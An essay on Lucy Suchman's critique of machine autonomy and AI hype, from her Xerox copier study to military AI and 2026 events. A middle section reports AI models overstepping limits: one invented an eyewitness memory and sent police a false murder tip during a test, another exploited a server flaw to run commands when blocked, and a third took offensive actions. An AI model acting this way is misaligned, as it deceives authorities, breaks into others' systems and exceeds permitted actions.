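# Lucy Suchman's critique of AI hype and the idea of autonomous machines

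## How Suchman came to question claims about intelligent machines

Lucy Suchman (born 1951) is an American anthropologist of technology and professor emerita at Lancaster University in England. For more than four decades she has studied what happens when people use machines that their makers describe as intelligent, and she is among the best-known critics of such descriptions. Her central claim is that talk of autonomous, intelligent machines hides the people, institutions and engineered settings that make the machines work. She therefore disagrees with the companies and officials who promote artificial intelligence (AI), and also with many people who warn that AI could escape human control, since in her view they too credit it with powers of its own.

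She came to this position by watching people try to make photocopies.

### From Berkeley to Xerox

Suchman trained as an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, where Laura Nader was urging colleagues to "study up", or turn from people on the margins of society to the elite institutions that hold power over them. By her account in *Openings* (Suchman, 2018), she wanted to observe the everyday workings of corporate power and looked for a multinational company that would let her in. She came by chance to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1979.

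By 1986 PARC, a computing research center, had roughly 200 computer scientists and two anthropologists, according to Suchman's *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021), which prints her conference talk from that year with later comments. Some of her colleagues were trying to build machines that could hold a conversation. She told her audience that this was "a preposterous enterprise on the face of it", and also an excellent place to find out what conversation involves. She brought the methods of ethnomethodology, the study of how ordinary people make sense of one another, and of conversation analysis, which works from detailed transcripts of recorded talk.

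### The photocopier study

Around the time Suchman arrived at PARC, Xerox was having trouble with a large new copier, the 8200. The company advertised it with a figure in a white lab coat and told users they only had to press the green start button. Customers complained that it was "too complicated". Suchman recounts in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007) that customer service managers travelled from Rochester, New York, to ask PARC for help. She spent about twenty hours watching new users in ordinary offices. They were visibly confused, and so was she, which persuaded her that she needed video.

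Suchman had one of the machines installed at PARC and filmed co-workers trying to use it. Leslie (2018), in *What the struggle to automate housework tells us about the limits*, describes how she showed Xerox executives a tape of two exasperated men failing to make double-sided copies. The executives scoffed until she told them that one of the men was Allen Newell, a founder of AI research and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. She concluded that the users were unfamiliar with this particular machine, and that their technical expertise did not make up for it. A better interface might help, but no design could remove the work of making sense of an unfamiliar object.

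Meanwhile her colleagues built a computerised "expert help system" to coach people through the copier's functions. Suchman filmed a second series of tapes, in which first-time users, some of them eminent computer scientists, used the copier with this system attached. She gave them tasks that she had seen cause trouble and then left them alone. She often had them work in pairs, because two people working together explain to each other what they think is going on, and she could record those explanations on film.

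Suchman (1985) describes how the help system worked in *Plans and Situated Actions*, the Xerox printing of her dissertation. The system first asked about the originals and the copies wanted. It used the answers to define a goal, selected a stored plan for that goal, and presented the plan on a screen as step-by-step instructions. The last instruction on each screen was for an action the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover or putting paper in a tray. Whenever a sensor detected a change, the program worked backwards from the final step of the procedure until it found a requirement that the machine's state did not meet. It then displayed the instruction for that step.

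The designers assumed that people who followed the instructions were carrying out the plan. If a user pressed a certain button at a certain point, they took her to be doing what the plan called for then. The program had no other information about her, such as what she said, what she was looking at, or what she had been trying to do five minutes earlier. It could not even detect whether a page was lying on the glass.

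Often this was enough. One pair restarted a job after finding that their original was too large for standard paper. Because the cover was still closed from the previous attempt, the program skipped three instructions they no longer needed and went straight to the start button, much as a considerate human helper would have.

Suchman laid out her transcripts in four columns. The first held the users' talk and the actions the machine did not register, the second the few actions its sensors detected, the third the effects the users could see, and the fourth the designers' rationale. In the 1986 talk, she compared the machine's access to its users with a view through a pin-hole.

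One of her recordings shows what the machine could not detect about its users. Two people want four copies of a three-page document. Older copiers took pages one at a time, but on this one the user loads the whole stack into a tray called the document handler. An instruction on the screen explains this, but the pair do not seem to consult it, and they put in only page one.

A sensor detects paper in the tray, which satisfies the requirement, and the screen changes to the instruction to press start. After a brief search, they find the start button on the display and select it. Four copies come out. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asks. She looks at the screen, which shows only that the copies have been made, and takes that as a yes. She removes page one, holds page two over the tray and asks whether the screen has told them to put it in yet, then puts it in. The screen now shows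 an instruction to remove the original. She starts to read it aloud, then decides she has already followed it by taking the first page out and putting the next one in.

The job stops there. She believes she has done her part and is waiting for copies of page two. The program will not continue until the tray is empty, because its sensor readings are the same as if someone had left the original behind after a finished job. Suchman calls this kind of trouble a garden path. Users do not notice the mistake when they make it, and by the time they discover that something is wrong, they can hardly trace the cause.

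Anyone who knew the copier would have realized from the question about "four of the first" that there were more pages, and could have fixed the problem by telling her to load them all together. People constantly clear up misunderstandings like this. Suchman quotes a medical interview in which a doctor asks a patient about palpitations and the patient replies that his feet don't hurt but sometimes swell. The doctor sees from the answer that the patient has misunderstood the word, explains it, and gets a proper reply. *Mutual intelligibility* is Suchman's term for the shared understanding that people build and repair moment by moment. People can reach it without understanding each other from the start, as long as they can notice when they don't.

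The copier could not detect its users' misunderstandings, and their conversational habits made things worse. In conversation, moving on usually signals that the last step was all right, so the pair read each new screen as approval. Suchman connects this with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a counsellor in another room. The counsellor's answers were random, but Suchman reports that the students found consistent advice in them and explained away contradictions by supposing that he had changed his mind or meant something deeper. People supply much of the intelligence in such exchanges themselves, and Suchman thought the same habit of finding sense in replies explained the success of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's conversation program of the 1960s, which some people mistook for a human being.

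### Plans and situated action

Everything the sensors registered fitted the stored plan until page two went into the tray. But from the start the two users had been copying a document page by page, which was not the job the plan described. So the plan neither controlled nor accurately described what they did. Suchman's alternative is *situated action*, the view that people work out what to do in response to circumstances, using plans as a resource rather than as a program that controls them.

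Suchman compares a plan to a map. The mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will have it in front of her. The map is useful only if the traveller can match it to the terrain, and she has to do this herself because the map does not contain the matching.

Suchman argues that even when everything goes according to plan, carrying out the plan takes abilities that it does not and could not fully specify. In her later comments on the talk, she rejects the common reading of her argument as saying that plans sometimes fail and people then improvise. The copier's instruction to load all the originals is a small example. It is meant for any user with any document, so each user has to work out what "all" means for her own papers. The program accepted one sheet as "all" because it had no way to detect the error.

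This is the basis of Suchman's claim about unequal access. The users could draw on their talk, the pages they were holding, their memory of other copiers and anything they happened to see. The machine had only a few changes of state and a fixed table of their meanings. Suchman concluded that designers of interactive machines were engineering substitutes for human communication more than simulating it.

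An engineer might answer that this copier only needed one more check, such as a question about the number of pages. Suchman granted in a footnote that such a test was easy to imagine, but she replied that a test substitutes for learning what people intend from what they say, and that testing would resolve some misunderstandings more readily than others. This seems right as a criticism of the help system, since its designers would have had to foresee each misunderstanding to test for it. The tapes are weaker evidence about machines in general, because they show a handful of novices using one prototype that could take in no language beyond selections on a screen.

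Suchman nevertheless draws the general conclusion. In 2021 she called the gap between plans and circumstances "a profound, and unsolved, problem for computational machines" and maintained that her argument from the 1980s still held. Systems that accept a user's own words have since removed the crudest part of the inequality seen on the tapes. A user can now ask whether the machine copied only the first page, and the machine receives the question as input. It is harder to say how much of the rest of the inequality remains. Suchman returned to machines that talk in a 2026 article on chatbots.

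### From the first book to the second

Berkeley accepted the dissertation in 1984, and Cambridge University Press published it in 1987 as *Plans and Situated Actions*. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) calls it "a landmark in the history of principled challenges" to "strong" AI, the doctrine that computers can in principle do whatever humans can. The book had more readers among computer scientists, especially interface designers, than among anthropologists.

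*Human-Machine Reconfigurations* reprints the 1987 text with new notes and adds chapters on later work in computing and robotics. In the 1980s Suchman asked what separates people from machines in an encounter like the one at the copier, but by 2007 she was asking how people come to see a machine as an agent and what follows when they do. Even in 1986 she declined to argue that the word "intelligence" applied only to people, and proposed to study how others had come to apply it to machines.

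Suchman uses the term *imaginary* for a widely shared picture of what a technology is and will become, which guides funding, design and policy. She stresses that people draw these pictures from their culture and history, and that the pictures have material effects. One example is the self-explanatory machine, which shaped how Xerox sold the 8200 and gave her colleagues their reason for building a help system.

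### Military computing

In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *AI and National Security*, Suchman traces her concern with military computing to her first years at PARC. Ronald Reagan's administration was then promoting the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a proposed shield against ballistic missiles. The Strategic Computing Initiative ran alongside it, and she describes it as a plan to bring AI into every part of the armed forces. With Severo Ornstein, a computer scientist at PARC, and other colleagues, she organised Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. The group first took up the automation of nuclear command and control, which its members thought a very bad idea.

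Her account merges events that were a couple of years apart. Stanford Libraries' *Guide to the Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility Records* dates the first organising to 1981 and the group's incorporation to 1983, the year both government programmes began. The alarm about nuclear command systems therefore came before Star Wars. Early members read military planning documents and criticised them on technical grounds, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, a history of the group. Suchman could contribute her research on the copier, since a missile warning system also has to fit a limited set of sensor readings to meanings that somebody fixed in advance. But she does not present her opposition as purely technical. She came of age during the Vietnam War and names it as a formative experience.

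In 2000 she left PARC for a chair at Lancaster. She writes in *Openings* that the move freed her from the constraints of her former position and let her return to the political concerns that had led her to study a corporation. She joined the campaign against autonomous weapons and in 2016 testified before the United Nations body debating them.

Besides her two books, she has since written journal articles, given interviews and started a blog, Robot Futures, as a new year's resolution for 2012. She wanted to write about robotics, AI and remotely controlled warfare in a way that was "more timely and critical than journal publications allow", as she explained that November in *Anthropological investigations of MIME-NET*, a post for a blog of anthropologists who study technology. Her Robot Futures posts are commentary, usually prompted by a recent event or document. Two examples appear on the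 *Lucy Suchman* page of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), of which she is a member. One, from 2012, sets the Obama administration's policy on armed drones against a meeting of its opponents in Washington. The other, from 2018, criticises a United Nations briefing paper on AI in weapons. Such posts show what she thinks of a claim soon after it is made, but unlike the copier study, they are not based on new fieldwork.

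## Machine autonomy and AI as a single thing

Suchman objects to the phrase "autonomous machine" even when the machine works. In her later work, she argues that no machine acts outside its relations with humans, so "autonomy" describes an arrangement of people and devices. She also argues that "AI" is a name for many techniques, which people have come to treat as one object with powers of its own. The claims are linked because people who accept that AI is a single thing can more easily believe that it acts alone.

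### Autonomy as an arrangement

The claim about autonomy comes from an interview with the German media scholar Caja Thimm, *There is no such thing as a machine...* (Suchman and Thimm, 2024). The title states the claim and goes on to deny that any machine acts outside relations with humans. The reasoning is roughly as follows, with one step taken from *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*.

People design every machine, power it, give it something to do, repair it and make sense of what it produces, and without them it would eventually stop. In the 2007 book, Suchman asks researchers to widen the unit they study, while admitting that every description has to draw a boundary somewhere. A military drone described as only an aircraft flies itself for much of a mission. If the description also includes its pilots, image analysts, satellite links and ground crew, a large team is flying it. The aircraft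 is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as autonomous depends on where the boundary is drawn and can't be settled by examining the aircraft alone.

Few people would deny the premise about dependence, but it is also true of people, which makes it a difficulty for the argument. A surgeon depends on her nurses, her teachers and the hospital's electricity supply, yet it still makes sense to ask how much she may decide without consulting anyone. Similarly, engineers who call a vehicle autonomous often mean only that nobody steers it for a certain stretch of road. Suchman's argument refutes the idea of a machine that needs nobody, but not the more ordinary claim that some machines need much less moment-to-moment direction than others, partly because of how they are built.

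### Neither inert tools nor fellow agents

Suchman does not claim that machines are inert tools and that people do all the acting. The copier misled its users in a way that neither they nor its designers had intended, which an inert tool does not do. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (2026) she writes that her point "is not to diminish the capacities of computational systems". She wants to make clear how they work and draw attention to the people and economic interests responsible for what they do.

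She also rejects the view, common among the AI researchers she worked beside, that a person and a suitably programmed computer are two examples of the same kind of agent. By 2007 she was asking instead how particular settings make people and machines "similar or different". For example, the managers of a call centre might make staff read from a script, then install a program that follows the same script. They have then made the staff and the program alike for that job. When a customer's problem is not in the script, the human may be able to depart from it while the program cannot, or the managers may have forbidden both to do so.

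Suchman's 2007 book and her 2026 article are in some tension. In the book she wanted to trace differences "without resorting to essentialist divides", while in the article she maintains that the differences that matter have persisted through every change of technology. She can hold both positions if she found the lasting differences by studying particular encounters rather than assuming them. Whether she did depends on her argument about the limits of computation, which needs separate examination.

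### Figures and wishful names

Even if autonomy belongs to an arrangement, audiences see it in the device. Suchman attributes this partly to *figuration*, the way words, images and demonstrations give something a recognisable character. Suchman wrote about robots with Claudia Castañeda, a scholar of science and culture, in "Robot Visions" (2014). A humanoid robot that stands alone on a stage, with a face and a first name, looks like an independent agent before it moves. Figuration need not involve any false statement, because it works through what the audience gets to see. A robot photographed with its technicians would make a different impression.

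Names can have the same effect. A *wishful mnemonic* is a name that credits a program with the ability it is meant to achieve. The phrase comes from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that colleagues were calling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" and then believing the label. He suggested a meaningless name such as "G0034", so that the programmer would have to show that the code understood anything. Suchman and the roboticist Noel Sharkey took up the phrase in "Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines" (2013), published in the newsletter of a society of AI researchers. Weapons are a worrying case because an official who reads that a system performs "target recognition" may suppose that it can tell a soldier from a farmer, when the software assigns patterns in an image to classes that somebody defined.

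Suchman found a paper copy of her 1986 talk in her basement and ran it through a scanner and character-recognition software. In her 2021 comments, she reports that the resulting text contained "errors of 'recognition' that no human reader would make". This amused her because the talk had been about this sort of difference between people and machines.

The charge that a name is wishful can go out of date. "Translate" was a wishful name for most programs of the 1980s, but it fairly describes many programs now. Each name needs checking against what the system can currently do, and sometimes the engineers' name will be accurate.

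### How "AI" came to be a thing

In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman (2023) uses *thingness* to mean the treatment of "AI" as one self-evident object with powers of its own. She asks how this treatment came about when people argue over nearly everything else about AI.

In a passage that the Canadian blogger Stephen Downes quotes, Suchman says that "AI" can be read as a label for the currently dominant computational techniques, which find statistical correlations in large datasets by adjusting a program's parameters in response to feedback. But people seldom use the term so narrowly. It seems to refer to something specific, yet nobody has to define it. Journalists, policymakers and members of the public who are unsure what it refers to assume that somebody else knows. Suchman calls this a "strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters".

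She then borrows a phrase from the philosopher of science Helen Verran, *hardening of the categories*. People sort the world into categories for some purpose, and a category hardens when they forget that they did the sorting and treat it as a fixed part of the world. "AI" has hardened like this. Once it looks like a stable object, people can invest in it, and their money pays for more techniques called AI, which make it look more solid. Suchman argues that controversy about AI can have a similar effect.

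Suchman thinks AI techniques themselves also make human judgements look like facts. Suppose a company wants software to rank job applicants. Someone marks each old application "strong" or "weak", perhaps in a hurry or guided by who got promoted. Engineers train a program on these marks, and it labels a new applicant "weak". A manager who reads the label takes it as a fact about the applicant, without seeing the human judgements behind it.

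*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) lends some support to this account of the word. It examines what influential technology commentators say in public and treats AI as a political concept that mobilises people. Its title fits Suchman's point about vagueness, since a confident forecast is hard to refute when its subject has no definition. Her claim that the vagueness is "strategic" is harder to establish, because a vague word can serve promoters without anyone having planned it. A broad label does harm when people credit the whole category with what one member can do, for instance when they trust a hiring program more because a different program excels at Go. The breadth isn't harmful in itself, since "medicine" covers both heart surgery and aspirin and few people are misled.

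Suchman wants people to ask where each technique is used, who runs it and what it does there. She does not deny that the techniques exist or are spreading.

### The people around the robot

The claim about autonomy fits robotics demonstrations particularly well. Yifan Miller spent a year inside a robotics laboratory, and the resulting paper appeared in the same journal volume as the Thimm interview. *Behind the Curtain* (Miller, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that had failed for months to take the cap off a bottle. One night its arm moved jerkily to the bottle and opened it, and the team cheered. The success became one second of a demonstration video. Viewers would not see the months of failure, or the engineers who had guided the robot's movements by hand, arranged the space to suit it and sometimes done the work for it.

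Miller also watched demonstrations given to live audiences. A speaker asked his humanoid for a hug and it embraced him, while an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement from just out of view. At a robot race, two engineers held a frame to catch the machine if it fell, and two more steered it by keyboard and remote control. The camera operator stood close to the team and kept all four out of the picture.

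Back in the laboratory, repairs took from several days to two weeks, and even experienced people made mistakes that forced them to take everything apart again. The engineers thought little of this work. "It's not that impressive at all," one of them told Miller. The labour goes unseen partly because of publicity, but also because the people who do it have learned to regard it as not worth mentioning.

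Miller concludes that machine autonomy "is not a real feature" but a performance. The hug and the race support this, since someone was controlling the robot while the audience thought it was acting alone. Repair differs from control, because mechanics keep a driverless train running without driving it. The robot stops hugging as soon as its operator takes off the headset, but a robot that can open bottles will keep opening them after the repair crew goes home, until something breaks. Both kinds of work deserve credit and pay, but only the operator's work shows that the claim of autonomy was false at the time.

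Suchman's claim is broader than Miller's and does not depend on deception. It would still apply to a robot that opened bottles unattended for a year, because people would have built it, set out the bottles and wanted them opened. But a buyer would learn much less from the claim in that case. Miller's cases are striking because the hidden people were doing what the audience admired.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

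A harder test is a case in which nobody was operating the system. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

The model was taking part in an automated test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes its task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. One of the random pages described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote a message offering possible information and saying, "I recall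 seeing someone matching the description", although the page gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The police website marked the message as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, ten weeks later, and told the police in early October. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

Suchman's approach works well here for questions of responsibility. People decided to run the test on randomly chosen live websites and wrote a list of prohibitions that left out forms. Anthropic's monitoring missed the submission for ten weeks. People could have done each of these things differently, and Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. The police also looked to the makers, saying in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits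 a false tip* (2026), a report from the Associated Press, that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

The news coverage also shows figuration. The headline of Sinkewicz's (2026) Fox Business report, *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account, submits false murder tip to police website*, presents the model as a lying witness and the company only as its owner. An editor could have written that Anthropic sent police a false tip during an automated test. That version assigns responsibility to the company, as Suchman would want, but it wrongly suggests that somebody at Anthropic wrote the message or knew about it. The model wrote the message and submitted the form without anyone approving either step.

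It is still unclear why the model did this. The instructions allowed it to submit a form, but they did not require it to invent a memory of a murder scene. A temporary worker with the same instructions would probably have moved on to another page. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. In one case Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models, could not reach a tool it needed on a university's server, so it found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run commands there. That explanation hardly fits the police tip, because no restriction was blocking the model. Anthropic tentatively thinks the model was only "producing example content for the task" and was not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, but it does not explain why the model treated a real police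 form like an exercise.

The evidence suggests that both the setting and the model contributed to the failures. According to PyTorchKR's summary for Korean developers (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of them. Anthropic adds that vague tasks are common in everyday use, so it also relies on training and screening programs. In a separate analysis of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Since the behaviour continued despite this change, part of the cause probably lies in the model.

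Suchman could reply that people also produced the model's tendencies, by training it. That is correct, and the people who train the model can change those tendencies. Anthropic says it is modifying its training, but to do so its researchers need to know what tendency the training produced and when it appears. Solubility is a property of sugar even though sugar dissolves only when there is water. Similarly, a model may submit false tips only when somebody connects it to the internet and gives it a loosely defined task, but its tendency to do so is still a property of the model. The relational account allows for such properties but doesn't explain them. It is much more useful for determining who is responsible for the tip than for predicting what the same model will do on the next website.

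### One model with many uses

The claim that "AI" is only a label for many unrelated techniques is much weaker when applied to general-purpose models. The incidents in Anthropic's report happened during web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection, all tasks unrelated to hacking. One such model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, whereas in the 1980s each of these jobs would have needed its own program and specialists. Suchman's 2023 definition already described something close to a single family of techniques.

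Suchman's charge still holds for how governments and companies use the word "AI". A minister who promises to "adopt AI" may mean a chatbot, a face-matching camera or a program that ranks benefit claims, and these can fail in different ways. Even the name "Claude" covers several models. Haiku 4.5 sent the police tip and Mythos Preview ran commands on the university's server, but a reader who sees only "Claude AI" in the headlines could easily think that one model did both.

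One can also reconstruct a reply about the general-purpose model from Suchman's 2023 request for closer attention to the "locations, politics, material-semiotic specificity, and effects" of these techniques. Particular people build even a single model, choose its training data and decide when to release it. Other people connect it to particular tools and use it in particular places. A mathematician who runs it beside a proof checker will find out when an argument is wrong. At Anthropic the automated test ran on the open web, and nobody noticed the false tip for ten weeks. On this view, knowing that a model is general doesn't help you much in predicting what will happen in either place unless you also know who is checking its output.

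That is sound advice for anyone deciding whether to deploy a model, but it gives up part of the original claim. The mathematician and the company can use the same model because it keeps its abilities in both settings, and its makers do not have to assemble a new technique for each job. The model is therefore at least one thing whose abilities people can study and compare across settings, even if "AI" is a poor name for it.

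## What machines can do in closed and open worlds

Suchman's argument about the limits of machines depends on the distinction between closed and open worlds. In a *closed world*, somebody has specified the possible inputs, actions and goals in advance. The usual example is the game of Go, and a mathematician who works with a proof checker is in something close to a closed world. An *open world*, such as a street, a war or the web, has relevant features that nobody can list in advance. Anthropic's automated test ran in an open world.

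Roughly, the argument is that a computer can respond only to digital input, so somebody must first turn the relevant features of a situation into data and define success in a form the program can calculate. In a closed world, people have done both before the program starts, but in an open world they can't be sure they have done either, because a feature nobody thought to record may prove decisive. A program's success in a closed world is therefore not, by itself, evidence that it will succeed in an open one.

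That conclusion is fairly modest. A machine might still do well in an open world, but a victory at Go doesn't show that it would. Suchman often goes further and claims that some human abilities can't be turned into input at all, which needs a separate argument.

She applies the distinction to robots in a conversation published by the AI Now Institute. Robots have to act in the world, and she says they have succeeded where engineers effectively closed it for them. On an automated assembly line, everything is laid out to suit the robot. An Amazon warehouse is similar, but it still needs many people "to fill the gaps" by handling what goes into and comes out of the machines. In her view, machine learning also works in a closed world, because the program looks for patterns within a fixed body of data.

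Worlds can be closed to different degrees. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, though a street is a standard example of an open world. Suchman could answer that the operators have partly closed the streets by mapping them in detail and employing staff to help when a car can't work out what to do. But cyclists and dogs still use those streets, and the cars usually cope with them. The distinction can predict where machines will succeed only if people classify each setting before seeing the results, rather than calling it closed because a machine succeeded there.

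### Films, pets and targets

In the 2021 interview with Hendrix, Suchman recalls a press conference at which Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had trouble defining AI. When a reporter asked for examples, he mentioned the systems that recommend films on Netflix and products on Amazon. Suchman thinks these tasks suit AI unusually well. Customers constantly update a neatly formatted record of what they watch and buy, and the company can test a model on it. Errors also matter little, because a bad film recommendation harms nobody.

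Her second comparison starts with pictures of cats and dogs. These are old, stable categories, and people can sort thousands of photographs into them without explaining how they do it. A company can pay pieceworkers to do the sorting, then use software to find statistical regularities in each pile, such as how pointed the ears are. Suchman asks her listeners to try the same procedure with combatants and non-combatants. In recent counter-terrorism wars, few fighters wore uniforms, and many had complicated ties to the civilians around them. It was deeply uncertain who belonged in which category, and a mistake could kill someone.

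Under the laws of war, a civilian loses legal protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting, so the same man may be a lawful target in the morning and not in the afternoon, even though he looks no different. Feedback is also a problem. A viewer who dislikes a film will stop watching it, but after an air strike, people may never learn who the dead man was. More photographs would solve neither problem, and Suchman doubts that further investment will stabilise such categories.

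She also distinguishes between hitting a chosen spot and knowing who is there, both of which officials call precision. A missile may hit exactly the spot its operators chose even though they had little idea who was standing there. Better guidance helps the missile hit that spot but doesn't help the operators identify the people there.

However, soldiers face the same uncertainty and also kill the wrong people. Good results on cats and dogs are almost no evidence that software can identify targets, but the comparison doesn't show that software would do worse than a frightened young soldier at a checkpoint. That claim needs evidence about both, unless the objection is a moral one, that only a person may make the decision. Suchman does hold that automating the decision may be unethical and illegal as well as unfeasible, but the ethical and legal objections would stand even if the software worked.

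### A primer for diplomats

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Shortly before their experts met in Geneva in April 2018, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) issued an introduction to AI for delegates without technical training. In *Unpriming the pump*, a post on her Robot Futures blog, Suchman (2018) goes through the introduction step by step, so the post is a good example of how she reads hype.

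UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018) opens by describing rapid progress in AI. Its main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and within three days beat an earlier version 100 games to 0. UNIDIR grants that the program has no direct military use, but takes the result to suggest that current AI can solve narrowly defined problems if there is a clear goal, a sufficiently constrained environment and a way to simulate the interactions.

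Suchman thinks the primer should have stressed these conditions as a warning about military use. Instead, its tone suggests that Go has changed the debate about weapons. She adds that a "clear" goal here must be one that a computer can calculate. An order to secure a village may be clear to an officer but not give a computer a goal it can calculate.

In the post's subtitle, Suchman accuses the primer of "remystifications". *Mystification* means describing a technique in a way that hides its workings, limits and human contributors, and even a true description can do this. UNIDIR correctly writes that AlphaGo Zero learned "without any human training data", but a delegate might easily picture a machine that taught itself, forgetting that people invented the game, programmed its rules and made winning the goal. Suchman makes a similar complaint about unsupervised learning, in which a program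 finds patterns in unlabelled data. The primer doesn't stress that a person still has to judge which patterns mean anything.

She also objects to the definition of AI as the study of "making machines intelligent", which she calls a tautology. She would define AI as the study of how to automate activities that people conventionally think require intelligence. Her definition is more useful to a diplomat, who can then ask which activity a given weapon automates and how much of it.

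The primer describes intelligence as the ability to find the best course of action and autonomy as the freedom a system has in pursuing its goals. According to the primer, more intelligent systems can handle harder tasks in more complex environments, so people could grant them more autonomy and they would succeed. Suchman calls this last step a "logical leap" and the crux of the debate over autonomous weapons.

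Suchman overstates the problem with the step from greater intelligence to coping with more environments. UNIDIR has already defined intelligence as an ability that extends over "a wide range of environments", so the step holds almost by definition. The assumption that a program which improves at Go becomes more intelligent in this sense does need evidence, and the primer's own text counts against it. UNIDIR says that all existing systems are narrow, and that AlphaGo reportedly played badly on a board of a different size. Suchman is right that the evidence does not support the conclusion, but the unsupported assumption comes before the sentence she picks out.

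Her reading is also a little unfair. Just after the passage she quotes, UNIDIR says that intelligent systems do not become more autonomous by themselves and that "humans choose to give machines more autonomy", which is close to her own view. In the primer's conclusion, it warns that war is adversarial and full of surprises, which makes such systems hard to test. She also confuses two DeepMind programs, dating AlphaGo Zero to December 2017, when the company released AlphaZero. AlphaZero used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. Although DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each game, AlphaZero was still the primer's best evidence that the methods were becoming more general, and she leaves it out of her post.

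### ELIZA and the computational sensorium

Conversation has no rulebook that defines every legal move, and Suchman has used it since the 1980s as her main example of what computation cannot capture. She discusses it again in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (19 October 2026), where she returns to Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, the first chatbot.

ELIZA searched a typed sentence for keywords and built a reply by fixed rules, so a remark about the user's mother might produce a question about family. Weizenbaum denied that the program was intelligent, since it was only a collection of procedures, but he still said that it made conversation with a computer possible. In her 1986 talk, Suchman thought he should have given up the claim about conversation instead. He had noticed that ELIZA worked by concealing its failure to understand, whereas a partner who wants to understand has to reveal the failure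 so that the other person can correct it. ELIZA therefore lacked a way to repair misunderstandings, which mutual intelligibility depends on.

According to *The Limits of Computation*, an article that uses ELIZA to examine ChatGPT, Weizenbaum later argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that human thought can't be reduced to logical functions. Suchman locates the limit of machines in what people do together rather than in thought. Harold Garfinkel, whose experiment with random advice she had cited in her study of the copier, was also interested in this social side of ELIZA. In *Machine Down*, Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023) examine his research on the program from 1967 to 1969 and observe that AI researchers have tended to credit successful exchanges mainly to the machine.

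The 2026 article describes the limit with the phrase *computational sensorium*. A sensorium is a creature's whole sensory apparatus, and the computational one is roughly everything that can reach a computer as digital input. In 2021 Suchman traced the idea to Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication from the 1940s, which others then treated as a model of human thought and social life as well as of signals. She sees lasting differences between people and machines in the capacity to build mutual intelligibility amid the unforeseen events of a shared open world, which she considers "irreducible" to digital input.

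Digital input does not rule out mutual intelligibility, since two friends can misunderstand each other and clear up the misunderstanding entirely by text message. Suchman would presumably reply that the friends bring bodies, memories and a common world to the few words on the screen. That is a good reply, but it shifts the argument from the input to the participants. The question is then whether a system trained on an enormous amount of human writing has acquired any of what the friends bring.

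In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) argue that such claims for language models rest on two false assumptions: that a language is a complete thing a model can capture, and that data can be complete. They are probably right that no collection of text contains a whole language. But the map in Suchman's comparison is also incomplete, and a traveller who can match it to the terrain can still use it. Experiments could partly settle how much of that matching a machine can do.

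### Results from 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

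This is consistent with Suchman's argument as she stated it, because the goal was a precise statement and software could check whether a proof had reached it. But the result is awkward for how she used the argument in 2018, when she described progress as confined to "highly constrained domains" and took her examples from games. A closed world can contain one of the hardest problems anyone has posed. It also isn't closed in every respect, since Lean's rules fix what counts as a valid step, but nobody could have listed in advance the ideas that would make a proof possible. A delegate in Geneva who concluded from AlphaGo Zero's limits that such systems would only ever win games would have been badly wrong.

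AI research is a harder case for Suchman, because much of it has no proof checker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how far coding agents, programs that write and run software over many steps, speed up the company's own research. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the March figure at 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

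A researcher who hands over half a day's work can hardly list every relevant file and possible error. The agent has to work out what the instruction means for the code in its current state, much as users of the copier had to work out what it meant to load all their originals. Suchman may be right that nobody can fully specify the abilities this takes, but the agents acquired them through training instead, and they now complete nearly half of such jobs.

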